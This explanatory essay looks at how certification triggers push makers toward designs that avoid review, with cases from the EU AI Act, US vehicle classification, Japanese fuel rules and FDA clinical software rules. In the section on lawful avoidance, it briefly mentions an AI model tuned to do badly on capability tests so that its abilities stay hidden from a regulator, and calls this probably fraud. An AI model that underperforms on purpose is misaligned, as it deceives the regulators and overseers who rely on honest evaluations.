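# How certification rules shape the design of AI systems, and how designs are fitted to avoid re-review

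## What certification and re-review are, and why products are designed around them

Certification is a decision that a product meets set requirements, after which its maker may sell it and its buyers may use it. Governments require it for aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the practice to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that grade students or decide who gets into a school. Re-review is a new assessment of a product that has already passed one, or of its successor. Both take time and money, so a rule that requires them for only some products gives manufacturers a reason to prefer designs that don't need them. A well-known example is Boeing's 737 MAX, which the company developed as an amendment to an airliner type first approved in 1967. Designs that avoid review are sometimes also safer, but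 they aren't necessarily so.

### Who certifies

In some industries a public authority decides whether to certify a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines each new aircraft, engine or propeller in the five phases set out in its *Original Design Approval Process*, and issues a type certificate to successful applicants. In Europe, authorities verify that a vehicle complies with regulations before its maker may market it, according to the ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve them, but it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

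An accredited third party is a private body that stands between the authority and the maker and checks other firms' products. Accreditation means that an outside body has confirmed the certifier is competent. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of radio transmitters, which private firms certify with the approval of the Federal Communications Commission. The primer follows the international standards organisation ISO, which keeps the word "certification" for third parties and calls a maker's own statement a supplier's declaration of conformity. Car regulators use "certification" for both, which is more convenient. "Conformity assessment" is the general name for testing, inspecting and attesting. In EU law it means the procedure by which a maker shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements.

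Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's own declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can take bad products off the market. Faulty cars can do serious harm, so the American system has to rely on penalties and on removing bad products from the market.

### Why a change reopens the question

An approval is based on evidence about one particular configuration. In *Shop Talk*, a question-and-answer column for aircraft owners, Peri quotes aviation law's definition of a "type design" as the drawings and specifications necessary to define the configuration. If the maker alters the wing, some of the old test results no longer describe the aircraft being built.

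Regulators can't re-examine a whole aircraft after every small change, so the rules sort changes by size. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Other changes are major and need separate approval. The federal rule *Changes requiring a new type certificate* makes the manufacturer apply for a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch.

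A review trigger is the condition that determines whether a product or a change needs assessment. Every trigger depends on someone's judgement or measurement, and the maker knows in advance roughly what will set it off.

### Three ways to fit a design to a rule

A maker can keep its product out of the reviewed category. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) presents this as a precedent for what AI firms might do.

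A maker can also present the product as equivalent to one already approved. American 510(k) clearance for medical devices works this way, which gives makers a reason to keep new devices similar to older ones.

The maker can instead keep each change too small to trigger re-review. This favours patches over redesigns, but ten small changes may together amount to a different product.

An avoidance design obeys the letter of the rule but is chosen at least partly because it avoids a trigger. The definition includes "partly" because engineers nearly always have other reasons as well.

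### A worked example

Suppose a firm sells an approved product with a known hazard, and its engineers propose two remedies. A full redesign would remove most of the hazard but would require a new review. A smaller redesign would remove some of the hazard and would not require a new review. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros.

| | Full redesign | Smaller redesign |
|---|---|---|
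| Earnings for the firm | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost of review | −0.3 | 0 |
| Cost of delay | −2.0 | 0 |
| **Net result for the firm** | **−1.3** | **0.6** |
| Harm spared to users | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Firm and users together | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The firm picks the smaller redesign because of the delay, and users go without 2 million of protection they could have had. Even if the review were free, the full redesign would lose the firm 1 million. With the 0.3 million fee but no delay, it would earn 0.7 million, more than the smaller redesign. At that fee, the firm prefers the full redesign only when delay costs it less than 0.1 million.

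The firm does not count harm to users in its calculation. Liability law could make the firm count it, but with these numbers the firm would change its decision only if it had to bear more than 95 per cent of its users' losses.

The combined totals in the bottom row are close. If the cost of delay is a real loss to everyone, the full redesign is only slightly better for society, and the firm deserves little blame for choosing the smaller one. But if the delay cost 1 million instead of 2 million, the combined totals would be 2.7 million for the full redesign and 1.6 million for the smaller one, and the firm would still choose the smaller one. Part of the cost of delay may also be sales lost to a competitor, which hurts the firm but leaves society about where it was. However, delay also postpones the users' protection, which the table leaves out.

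If the trigger for re-review is lowered to cover the smaller redesign as well, the firm loses 1.7 million on that redesign and still loses 1.3 million on the full one. If it is free to make no change, it will choose that, and users will lose the 1 million of protection they had.

### What the AI Act is expected to cost

Yew and colleagues say that bringing a system into compliance with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs, which makes avoidance attractive. For the €400,000 they cite the EU's Medical Devices Regulation and *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024), an interview study of 21 companies. For the 17 per cent they cite *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), though CEPS, a Brussels think tank, published that note to complain about how other people were using the number.

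The 17 per cent figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. CEPS points out that the figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. After allowing for existing good practice and learning over time, Renda and colleagues cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36 per cent, to roughly 11 per cent of development cost. Having an outside body examine a single product would add €16,800 to €23,000.

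Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a release from the Center for Data Innovation, gave the €400,000 figure as the upper limit for a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system. CEPS called this too high and guessed that the Center had added two numbers from the study, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the documented procedures by which a firm controls its own work) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The guess may be right, but Renda and colleagues did the same addition. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, they arrive at €264,400 to €401,450 for the first product in the first year.

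So the dispute is about how many firms start without a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff maintained that most companies making AI already have one and that including the cost would be "misleading". The cost estimate rests largely on the experience of one specialist in health software at Philips, though six of eleven respondents at an expert workshop thought his numbers the most realistic. Critics have since estimated higher costs. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, while Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of that size without a quality system.

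None of the study's figures includes delay, though Renda and colleagues describe late entry to the market as a major cost. They also found qualified notified bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party assessments under EU law, in "extremely short supply", which suggests long queues. If delay costs AI firms anywhere near as much as it does in the invented example, the published estimates leave out the largest part of the incentive. Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid making regulated AI at all.

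These forecasts were also made in 2021, about a draft. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledged that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made the burden "heavier than expected".

### Lawful avoidance and fraud

Yew and colleagues are worried about "avoision", a term from legal theory for behaviour between avoidance and evasion. They count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and benefits the firm. They sort the possibilities under the AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the firm escapes. A firm can stay outside the Act's scope and escape all of it, fit an exemption and escape all or part of it, or fall into a lighter category and have fewer duties.

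| Tier | What the rule counts | What it can miss | Repairs the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether a system runs on machines with some autonomy, and whether it or its output reaches the EU | AI advice that a person merely passes on, or that ordinary software repackages | State in amendments or technical standards that such arrangements remain in scope |
| Exemptions | Whether work is solely for research, or carries an open-source licence | Research that leaks into commercial products; "open" releases that outsiders cannot really use | Specify in standards what a release must contain |
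| Categories | The purpose the maker declares, the computation used in training, the firm's role as provider or user | Products just across a boundary that carry the same risk | Independent risk assessment; agreed methods for counting computation |

The tiers do not correspond one-to-one to the three ways of fitting a design to a rule. Most entries are cases of staying outside a category. Keeping changes small appears in the third tier, where a firm that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and so has a reason to make only smaller changes. Equivalence does not appear because the AI Act has no route to approval by comparison with an earlier product.

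The taxonomy is best read as a list of places to look, because it offers little evidence of what firms actually do. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documentation of such conduct under the Act so far and argue mostly from precedents in other fields. This is partly because firms have had few high-risk duties to avoid. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

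Yew and colleagues blur the line between legal and illegal conduct when they liken an AI model tuned to do badly on capability tests to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions during testing. Volkswagen broke the law and pleaded guilty in the United States, so its conduct does not meet the first of their own criteria. A developer that hid a model's abilities from a regulator would probably be committing fraud as well.

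One workable way to draw the line is to ask whether the product would still fall outside the trigger if the reviewer knew everything the maker knows. The irradiated crops would, but Volkswagen's cars would not. Some cases stay doubtful until a court rules. When users sued Google under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company argued that the statute did not cover processing on remote servers, and the district court refused to dismiss the suit. No court had interpreted the AI Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they concede that some of their strategies may not work.

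### When fitting a design to a rule does no harm

Many avoidance designs fail the second test because the lawmaker wanted them or would not mind them. For example, AI that serves as a "safety component" can bring a product into the AI Act's high-risk class, but the 2026 amendment leaves out AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or better performance. A lift manufacturer might therefore let AI decide which car to send to which floor and leave the brakes to a conventional mechanism that engineers know how to test. This would avoid the rule without leaving passengers worse off. But the provider determines the intended purpose, so an authority still has to check that nobody's safety depends in practice on the "convenience" feature.

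A trigger can also push designers toward simpler products. The AI Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. If a bank replaces a machine-learning model with a short list of written rules, even purely to escape the Act, an auditor can read the new system line by line. If the bank keeps the model and has it feed the list, the system is described differently but the risk remains.

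Some fitting is unavoidable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and wherever a legislature sets one, some products will fall just below it. Yew and colleagues themselves acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions. An auditor needs to know whether the feature that triggers review is also the source of the danger. If it is, a maker who removes the feature to avoid review also removes the danger.

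## Drawing the category line: what vehicle rules show

For more than thirty years, a removable back seat could make an American car count as a truck. The seat barely affected fuel use, but it determined which of two fuel economy targets applied, and the truck target was much easier to meet. Fuel economy rules and import tariffs aren't safety reviews, but they attach a known financial cost to each category, which makes it easier to see how designers respond when obligations change sharply between categories.

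### The removable seat

Congress set up the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme after the oil embargo of 1973–74. Each carmaker has to reach one average for its passenger cars and another for its light trucks. In 2004 these were 27.5 and 20.7 miles per gallon. According to NHTSA's *Reforming the Automobile Fuel Economy Standards Program* (2003), the gap encouraged manufacturers to offer vehicles that counted as trucks. A model that does 24 miles per gallon lowers a firm's car average, but if the firm can classify it as a truck, it raises the truck average without any change to the engine.

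NHTSA drew the line between passenger cars and light trucks in 1977, based on the vehicles then on the road. eCFR's *Non-passenger automobile* gives the version in force in July 2026. A vehicle can qualify as a light truck if it is built to carry more than ten people, provide living quarters, carry goods on an open bed, give more space to cargo than to passengers, or leave a flat cargo floor once the owner has removed or stowed the rear seats. It can also qualify as an off-road vehicle if it has either four-wheel drive or a maximum loaded weight above 6,000 pounds, and meets four out of five measurements, such as 20 centimetres of clearance under the body.

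The flat-floor clause made sense in 1977, when a removable seat was a fair sign that a vehicle was derived from a truck. Makers derived passenger vans with removable seats from cargo vans, and built station wagons, whose seats folded, on car chassis. In 1980 Chrysler asked NHTSA to make sure that future compact passenger vans would count as trucks. NHTSA answered that large vans already did, because their owners could remove the rear seats to get a flat floor. An engineer could read that answer as a specification. NHTSA later wrote that it thought the decision had contributed to the minivan market.

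Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a tall five-seat hatchback from model year 2001, qualified as a light truck in the same way, though it was much smaller. It counted as one because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat floor. It could not have qualified as an off-road vehicle, since it had front-wheel drive and weighed well under 6,000 pounds. The removable seats were also useful to owners, who could take them out to carry large items such as a sofa.

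Yew and colleagues instead write that Chrysler got the truck classification because of the distance between the wheels, then imported the vehicles as passenger cars and removed the seats to avoid a tariff. They appear to have combined two cases. Wheelbase isn't one of the criteria (it affects one of the off-road angles, which didn't matter for this car), and the tariff case involved Ford, not Chrysler.

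NHTSA eventually closed the PT Cruiser's route. From model year 2012, a vehicle that relies on the flat floor needs at least three rows of seats as standard equipment, which gave designers a reason to add a third row. Other fixes that NHTSA considered in 2003 would have had worse side effects. Tougher off-road measurements would probably have led to taller vehicles with a higher centre of gravity, and 10,666 Americans had died in rollover crashes in 2002. The agency conceded that "any system of distinctions will drive vehicle design."

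It is hard to say whether the line made people less safe. It favoured minivans, which NHTSA research found to be among the safest vehicles, but also sport utility vehicles, where rollovers accounted for 61 per cent of occupant deaths. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to loosen the standards, NHTSA blamed the separate targets for almost eliminating the station wagon. That probably overstates their effect, since many buyers liked sitting higher up and the agency was arguing against the old programme.

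S&P Global, a consultancy, expected the same proposal to make minivans and most three-row crossovers count as cars again by removing the three-row route to truck status. A vehicle claiming off-road ability would have to pass all four remaining measurements, instead of four out of five. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final rule signed on 25 September 2026, amended vehicle classification. By then the line between cars and trucks mattered much less, because Congress had cut the fine for missing the standards to zero in 2025, leaving carmakers little reason to build a truck to avoid the car target.

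### The seats Ford threw away

The United States charged a duty of 2.5 per cent on imported passenger vehicles and 25 per cent on cargo vans. From 2009, Ford shipped its Transit Connect vans from Turkey, all with a second row of seats so that customs would class them as passenger vehicles. If the customer had ordered a cargo van, workers removed the seats at the port after customs clearance and bolted a steel panel over the footwell. The seats were recycled or discarded.

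The Federal Circuit's appeal ruling, *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), describes how Ford made the seats cheaper over time. Ford removed the head restraints, the mechanism for tumbling the seat forward and several of the wires that support a passenger's back, and it stopped painting the visible metal. It built each van to order, so it knew at the factory which seats nobody would use.

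Two courts disagreed on these undisputed facts. The Court of International Trade considered the van as imported, with its seats, belts and child locks, and called Ford's approach legitimate tariff engineering. The Federal Circuit reversed. The lower tariff was for vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges held that this wording required them to consider how Ford intended the van to be used. The van shared its chassis with the Ford Focus, which suggested a passenger vehicle, but the stripped-down seats, bare metal floor and brochures promoting the cargo area outweighed that.

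The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million, which also settled claims that it had understated the value of some vans. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* notes that the claims are only allegations, with no finding of liability. About half the money was for lost duties and the rest was penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford must also ask customs for an advance ruling on certain vehicles that it starts importing over the next five years. This may be the most useful term in the settlement, because disputes would be argued before the first shipment instead of fifteen years after it.

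The PT Cruiser would have counted as a truck even if the regulator had known everything Chrysler knew, whereas the Transit Connect was classified as a cargo van once judges considered Ford's plans. This is partly because the rules were worded differently. Anyone can check whether a floor is flat, but that check doesn't cover why it is flat. A test of what a product is "principally designed for" lets an authority disregard temporary seats, but honest firms may not know which category their products fall into until a court rules.

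A vehicle's category can also depend on when it is classified. Customs officers classify a vehicle on arrival, whereas the fuel economy regulator measures a van's cargo space "as sold to the first retail purchaser". A van could therefore correctly be classified as a car at the port and as a truck at the dealer's. To guard against optional seats, the regulator measures the cargo space of a van sold with a second row with that row installed, even if the maker calls it optional.

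### Japan's weight steps

Unlike the two American cases, Japan's fuel economy rules give some idea of how common such designs are across a whole market, because they set easier targets for heavier cars and the targets fall in steps. Under the targets for 2010, a car of 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres on a litre of petrol, and a car of 1,266 kilograms only 13. A manufacturer with a car just below a step could add a little weight to qualify for the easier target instead of improving fuel economy by almost a quarter.

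In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) found that the weights of cars on the Japanese market bunched just past the steps. An early draft put the share of vehicles bunched there at 10 per cent. The altered cars were about 110 kilograms heavier on average. Ito and Sallee also followed individual models through redesigns under a later scheme, which offered incentives to cars that beat a stepped target. A maker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both.

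A heavier car tends to protect its occupants but endanger the people it hits. The draft estimates that this kind of harm to others costs $1,500 for each altered car, or $700 million a year across Japan. The two figures imply about 470,000 altered cars a year, roughly a tenth of the market, which is consistent with the bunching estimate. The dollar amounts are much less certain than the bunching, since they depend on crash statistics and on the value economists put on a life. Still, although it involved no deception, this is the clearest case in the vehicle evidence of a category line making products more dangerous.

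Regulators can replace the steps with a smooth curve. NHTSA considered this in 2003, when it was looking at weight-based standards for American trucks, because a jump in the standard might distort behaviour near it. Under a smooth curve, an extra kilogram brings a small reward at every weight instead of a large one near a step, so carmakers still have an incentive to build heavier cars.

A single target for all cars removes that pressure and creates the opposite one. Most members of a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the smaller, lighter cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly a response to CAFE, probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. NHTSA later found that removing weight from light cars increases deaths, while removing it from the heaviest trucks might prevent a few. A regulator choosing between a flat target and a sloping one therefore needs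 to know which vehicles manufacturers will change.

### Who is driving

The main category line for automated driving depends on what the manufacturer asks of the person in the driver's seat, rather than on physical features inspectors can measure, such as a car's weight or floor dimensions.

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives under set conditions and the person may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive. Under SAE's standard, levels are assigned according to the manufacturer's design intent rather than measured. Two cars with similar cameras and software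 can therefore have different levels because only one maker tells its customers to keep watching the road.

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy a Level 3 system on public roads, but not to sell a Level 2 system. In Europe, a maker that stays at Level 2 still needs approval, but under a different regulation. UN Regulation 157 has covered Level 3 lane-keeping since 2021. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance and requires checks that the driver is paying attention.

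Tesla told the California department in late 2020 that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2. It sold the software as "Full Self-Driving" and added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. Tesla had good reasons for the classification besides the permit. Level 2 was accurate because the software made mistakes that a driver had to catch, and supervision allowed Tesla to offer one system on almost any road using fairly cheap cameras. But the name gave customers a different impression, and in December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had been deceptive.

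A Level 2 system depends on the driver's attention for safety, but drivers find it harder to stay attentive as the system gets better at driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged while using Autopilot. NHTSA did not need approval power to secure the recall, because it can act against safety defects at any level of automation. But it acted after years of use on public roads, which is when regulators usually find problems under self-certification.

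Mercedes-Benz instead sought approval for a Level 3 system. Germany approved its Drive Pilot in December 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and Nevada and California admitted it in 2023. A car that lets its driver look away has to keep control for a while when something breaks, so Mercedes fitted duplicate steering and braking systems and a lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser light. The benefit to customers was some free time in traffic jams. In January 2026, German press reports said Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand, while promoting a more capable Level 2 system.

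Regulation only partly explains that retreat. A car that can be trusted without supervision is expensive to build even without review, and many buyers seem to prefer a car that helps them on every road to one that they can leave unsupervised on only a few. The category line adds to this existing incentive. The extra review falls on the firm that built in the spare brakes, which should worry regulators.

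### Standards that assume a driver

American vehicle safety standards create the opposite problem by keeping some designs from changing. They were written for vehicles with a human driver, and require such things as a foot-operated brake and a rearview mirror. A manufacturer that leaves out the brake pedal can't certify that its vehicle meets a standard requiring one. It can keep the controls or ask NHTSA for an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards in 2022 to accommodate vehicles without steering wheels, but did not remove the assumption of a human driver from other standards.

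General Motors asked for an exemption in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a box-shaped robotaxi with facing seats and no controls. It shelved the Origin in July 2024 before getting an answer and said its Cruise subsidiary would use the next Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric car. The company cited regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's unusual design and the Bolt's much lower cost per vehicle. The standards were not the only factor, because Cruise had also had a bad year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

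Waymo put its equipment into cars that already had steering wheels and pedals, starting with models from Chrysler and Jaguar, so it needed no exemption and was not subject to the cap. Using existing cars also saved it the cost of developing one and gave staff a simple way to move a stuck vehicle.

Amazon-owned Zoox declared in 2022 that its purpose-built robotaxi met the existing standards even though it had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim and closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration use and Zoox agreed to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles complied. Zoox's interpretation of the standards had stood for three years before NHTSA resolved the matter through an exemption.

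Tesla unveiled its two-seat Cybercab in October 2024, also without a steering wheel or pedals. Leaving them out saves money and space, and suits a vehicle that Tesla means to run as a taxi. A year later the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the car could have both if regulators required them. Adding them would make the car easier to certify but would do little for passengers, who aren't supposed to use them.

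NHTSA has been rewriting the standards one at a time. PolicyRisk's *Government Finally Retires 2006-Era Window Rules*, a digest of federal notices from 2026, describes changes to the requirements for defrosting, wiping and washing windscreens. The changes exempt cars without steering wheels or pedals from rules meant for human drivers, though makers may still fit the equipment.

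## Drawing the category line for software that advises a human

A Level 2 car needs no permit in California because a person stays responsible for the driving. Lawmakers have drawn a similar line for software that advises doctors and officials. If a person makes the decision, the maker can often skip the review that an automatic system would need. That makes sense when the person can spot bad advice. But an inspector can't tell from the product alone whether the person can, so the rules depend on things the maker controls, such as what the software displays and who sees it.

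### The American exemption for clinical software

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses information or suggestions about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
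2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

These criteria affect what makers build. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's interpretation of the statute, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report can escape regulation, but software that also analyses the scan can't. Leaving out the scan analysis removes the risk that the software misreads a scan, but also the chance that it catches a tumour the radiologist missed.

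FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software as a device if it gave the doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that developers apparently had to offer a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. This rewarded developers for adding options, whether or not the additions were any good.

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced that guidance without asking for public comment. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now won't enforce the device requirements. It treats several risk scores the same way, though in 2022 it had counted any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output. It also accepts a shorter explanation that puts the most useful information first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the old disclosure requirements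 as almost impossible to meet.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) states that single-answer software can now qualify for the exemption, but FDA's wording is narrower. Such software is still a device, and FDA has only decided not to enforce device requirements against it. As Gonzalez and Newberger observe, the agency can reverse that decision, and a maker that relied on it would then have an unreviewed device on the market.

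FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a boost for AI, but the guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a label might describe. Covington notes that FDA still hasn't explained how it will treat chatbots for doctors, or how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

### A heart-risk tool that moves across the line

FDA's examples of software it will not regulate include a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test, and shows the doctor the result. If the maker changes the output to the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate the tool, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check its reasoning. FDA will also regulate the tool if the maker adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

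The line is unclear for predictions more than 24 hours ahead. FDA would leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but would regulate one that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements. A maker whose model could warn of danger a week ahead therefore has a reason to offer only a longer-range forecast, even if doctors would find the warning more useful.

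Whether software counts as a device also depends on what its maker explains to the doctor. FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which its maker trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The doctor gets a list of options and has time to consider them. FDA still counts the tool as a device because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the maker tested it on separate cases, or what led to the suggestions. If the maker disclosed all this, the tool could no longer count as a device, even with the same model. The heart-risk tool could likewise lose FDA's leniency if its maker withheld the same information. This gives makers a reason to disclose, which is useful if doctors read the disclosures.

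FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised the same day, has a worse effect. FDA had earlier told WHOOP, whose wristband estimates blood pressure, that such a measurement was inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Now a band can avoid review if its maker intends it solely for wellness. The maker may suggest that the wearer see a doctor but may not call the reading abnormal. To stay outside the category, the maker must therefore give a vaguer warning, which Gonzalez and Newberger expect to confuse people.

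### The conditions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and migration. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

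| Condition | Example that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with past practice | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
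| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the laws that bear on a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job. A tool that scores job applicants on their suitability therefore can't be exempted under Article 6(3), however carefully a recruiter reviews the scores. The Commission applies the profiling rule even to a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions, if the tool also evaluates the recruiters.

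The Commission's reasoning is stricter than FDA's. FDA will not regulate some software that recommends one antibiotic for a patient, while the Commission considers that software recommending an outcome in a specific case plays a decisive role. The two positions apply to different products, because Article 6(3) does not cover AI that is high-risk as part of a separately regulated product such as a medical device.

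The provider itself decides whether Article 6(3) applies. It must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, can demand the assessment and re-examine the classification. If it disagrees, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

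The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, kept the registration duty but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the entry. The register will still show which condition a provider relies on, but anyone who wants the provider's reasons will have to get the assessment itself.

### Disclaimers and general-purpose products

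A use counts as listed only if it is part of the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk class by stating that customers must not use its product for hiring, for example. The European Commission considers such a statement insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use anyway. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. The Federal Circuit similarly gave weight to brochures promoting the cargo area of Ford's vans.

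Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring that a person be involved. If several AI components together materially influence a decision, the Commission would classify them as one system, even if some of them would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on their own. The same would apply to teams of AI agents.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. By early December it had apparently not adopted them.

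### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Critics argue that adding a human reviewer can change a product's legal category without making it safer. If the software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases and the reviewer approves everything, the same 500 people suffer as under full automation. Adding a layer of ordinary software can also change the category without improving safety, as in the earlier example of a bank whose model feeds a list of written rules.

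In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools and someone to blame when the tools fail.

FDA shares some of this concern. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, though Cooley complains that it cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer experiments support FDA's warning. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced and about 46 per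 cent for the very experienced.

Explanations may not help much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases. Their accuracy fell from 73 per cent without AI to about 62 per cent with a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model made no significant difference. FDA asks for much more than highlighted pictures, so the study doesn't fully test the agency's explanation criterion, but it gives reason to doubt that disclosure alone makes a doctor independent of the software.

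People screening job applicants seem no more resistant. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates with help from simulated AI that preferred certain racial groups. Participants without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates, but those with strongly biased AI followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time. This was an online experiment, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might be more careful.

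Even weak review prevents some harm, which is a good reply to the critics. At the radiologists' rates, a reviewer would catch between 100 and 230 of the 500 mistakes. This estimate is rough because it ignores good advice that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and because reviewers may pay less attention when mistakes are rarer than in the experiment. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both.

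Human review therefore works best where the reviewer can draw on more knowledge than the software. Lighter rules for advisory software also give makers a reason to keep the reviewer. If advisory and automatic systems faced the same certification requirements, some makers would save money by automating the decision completely.

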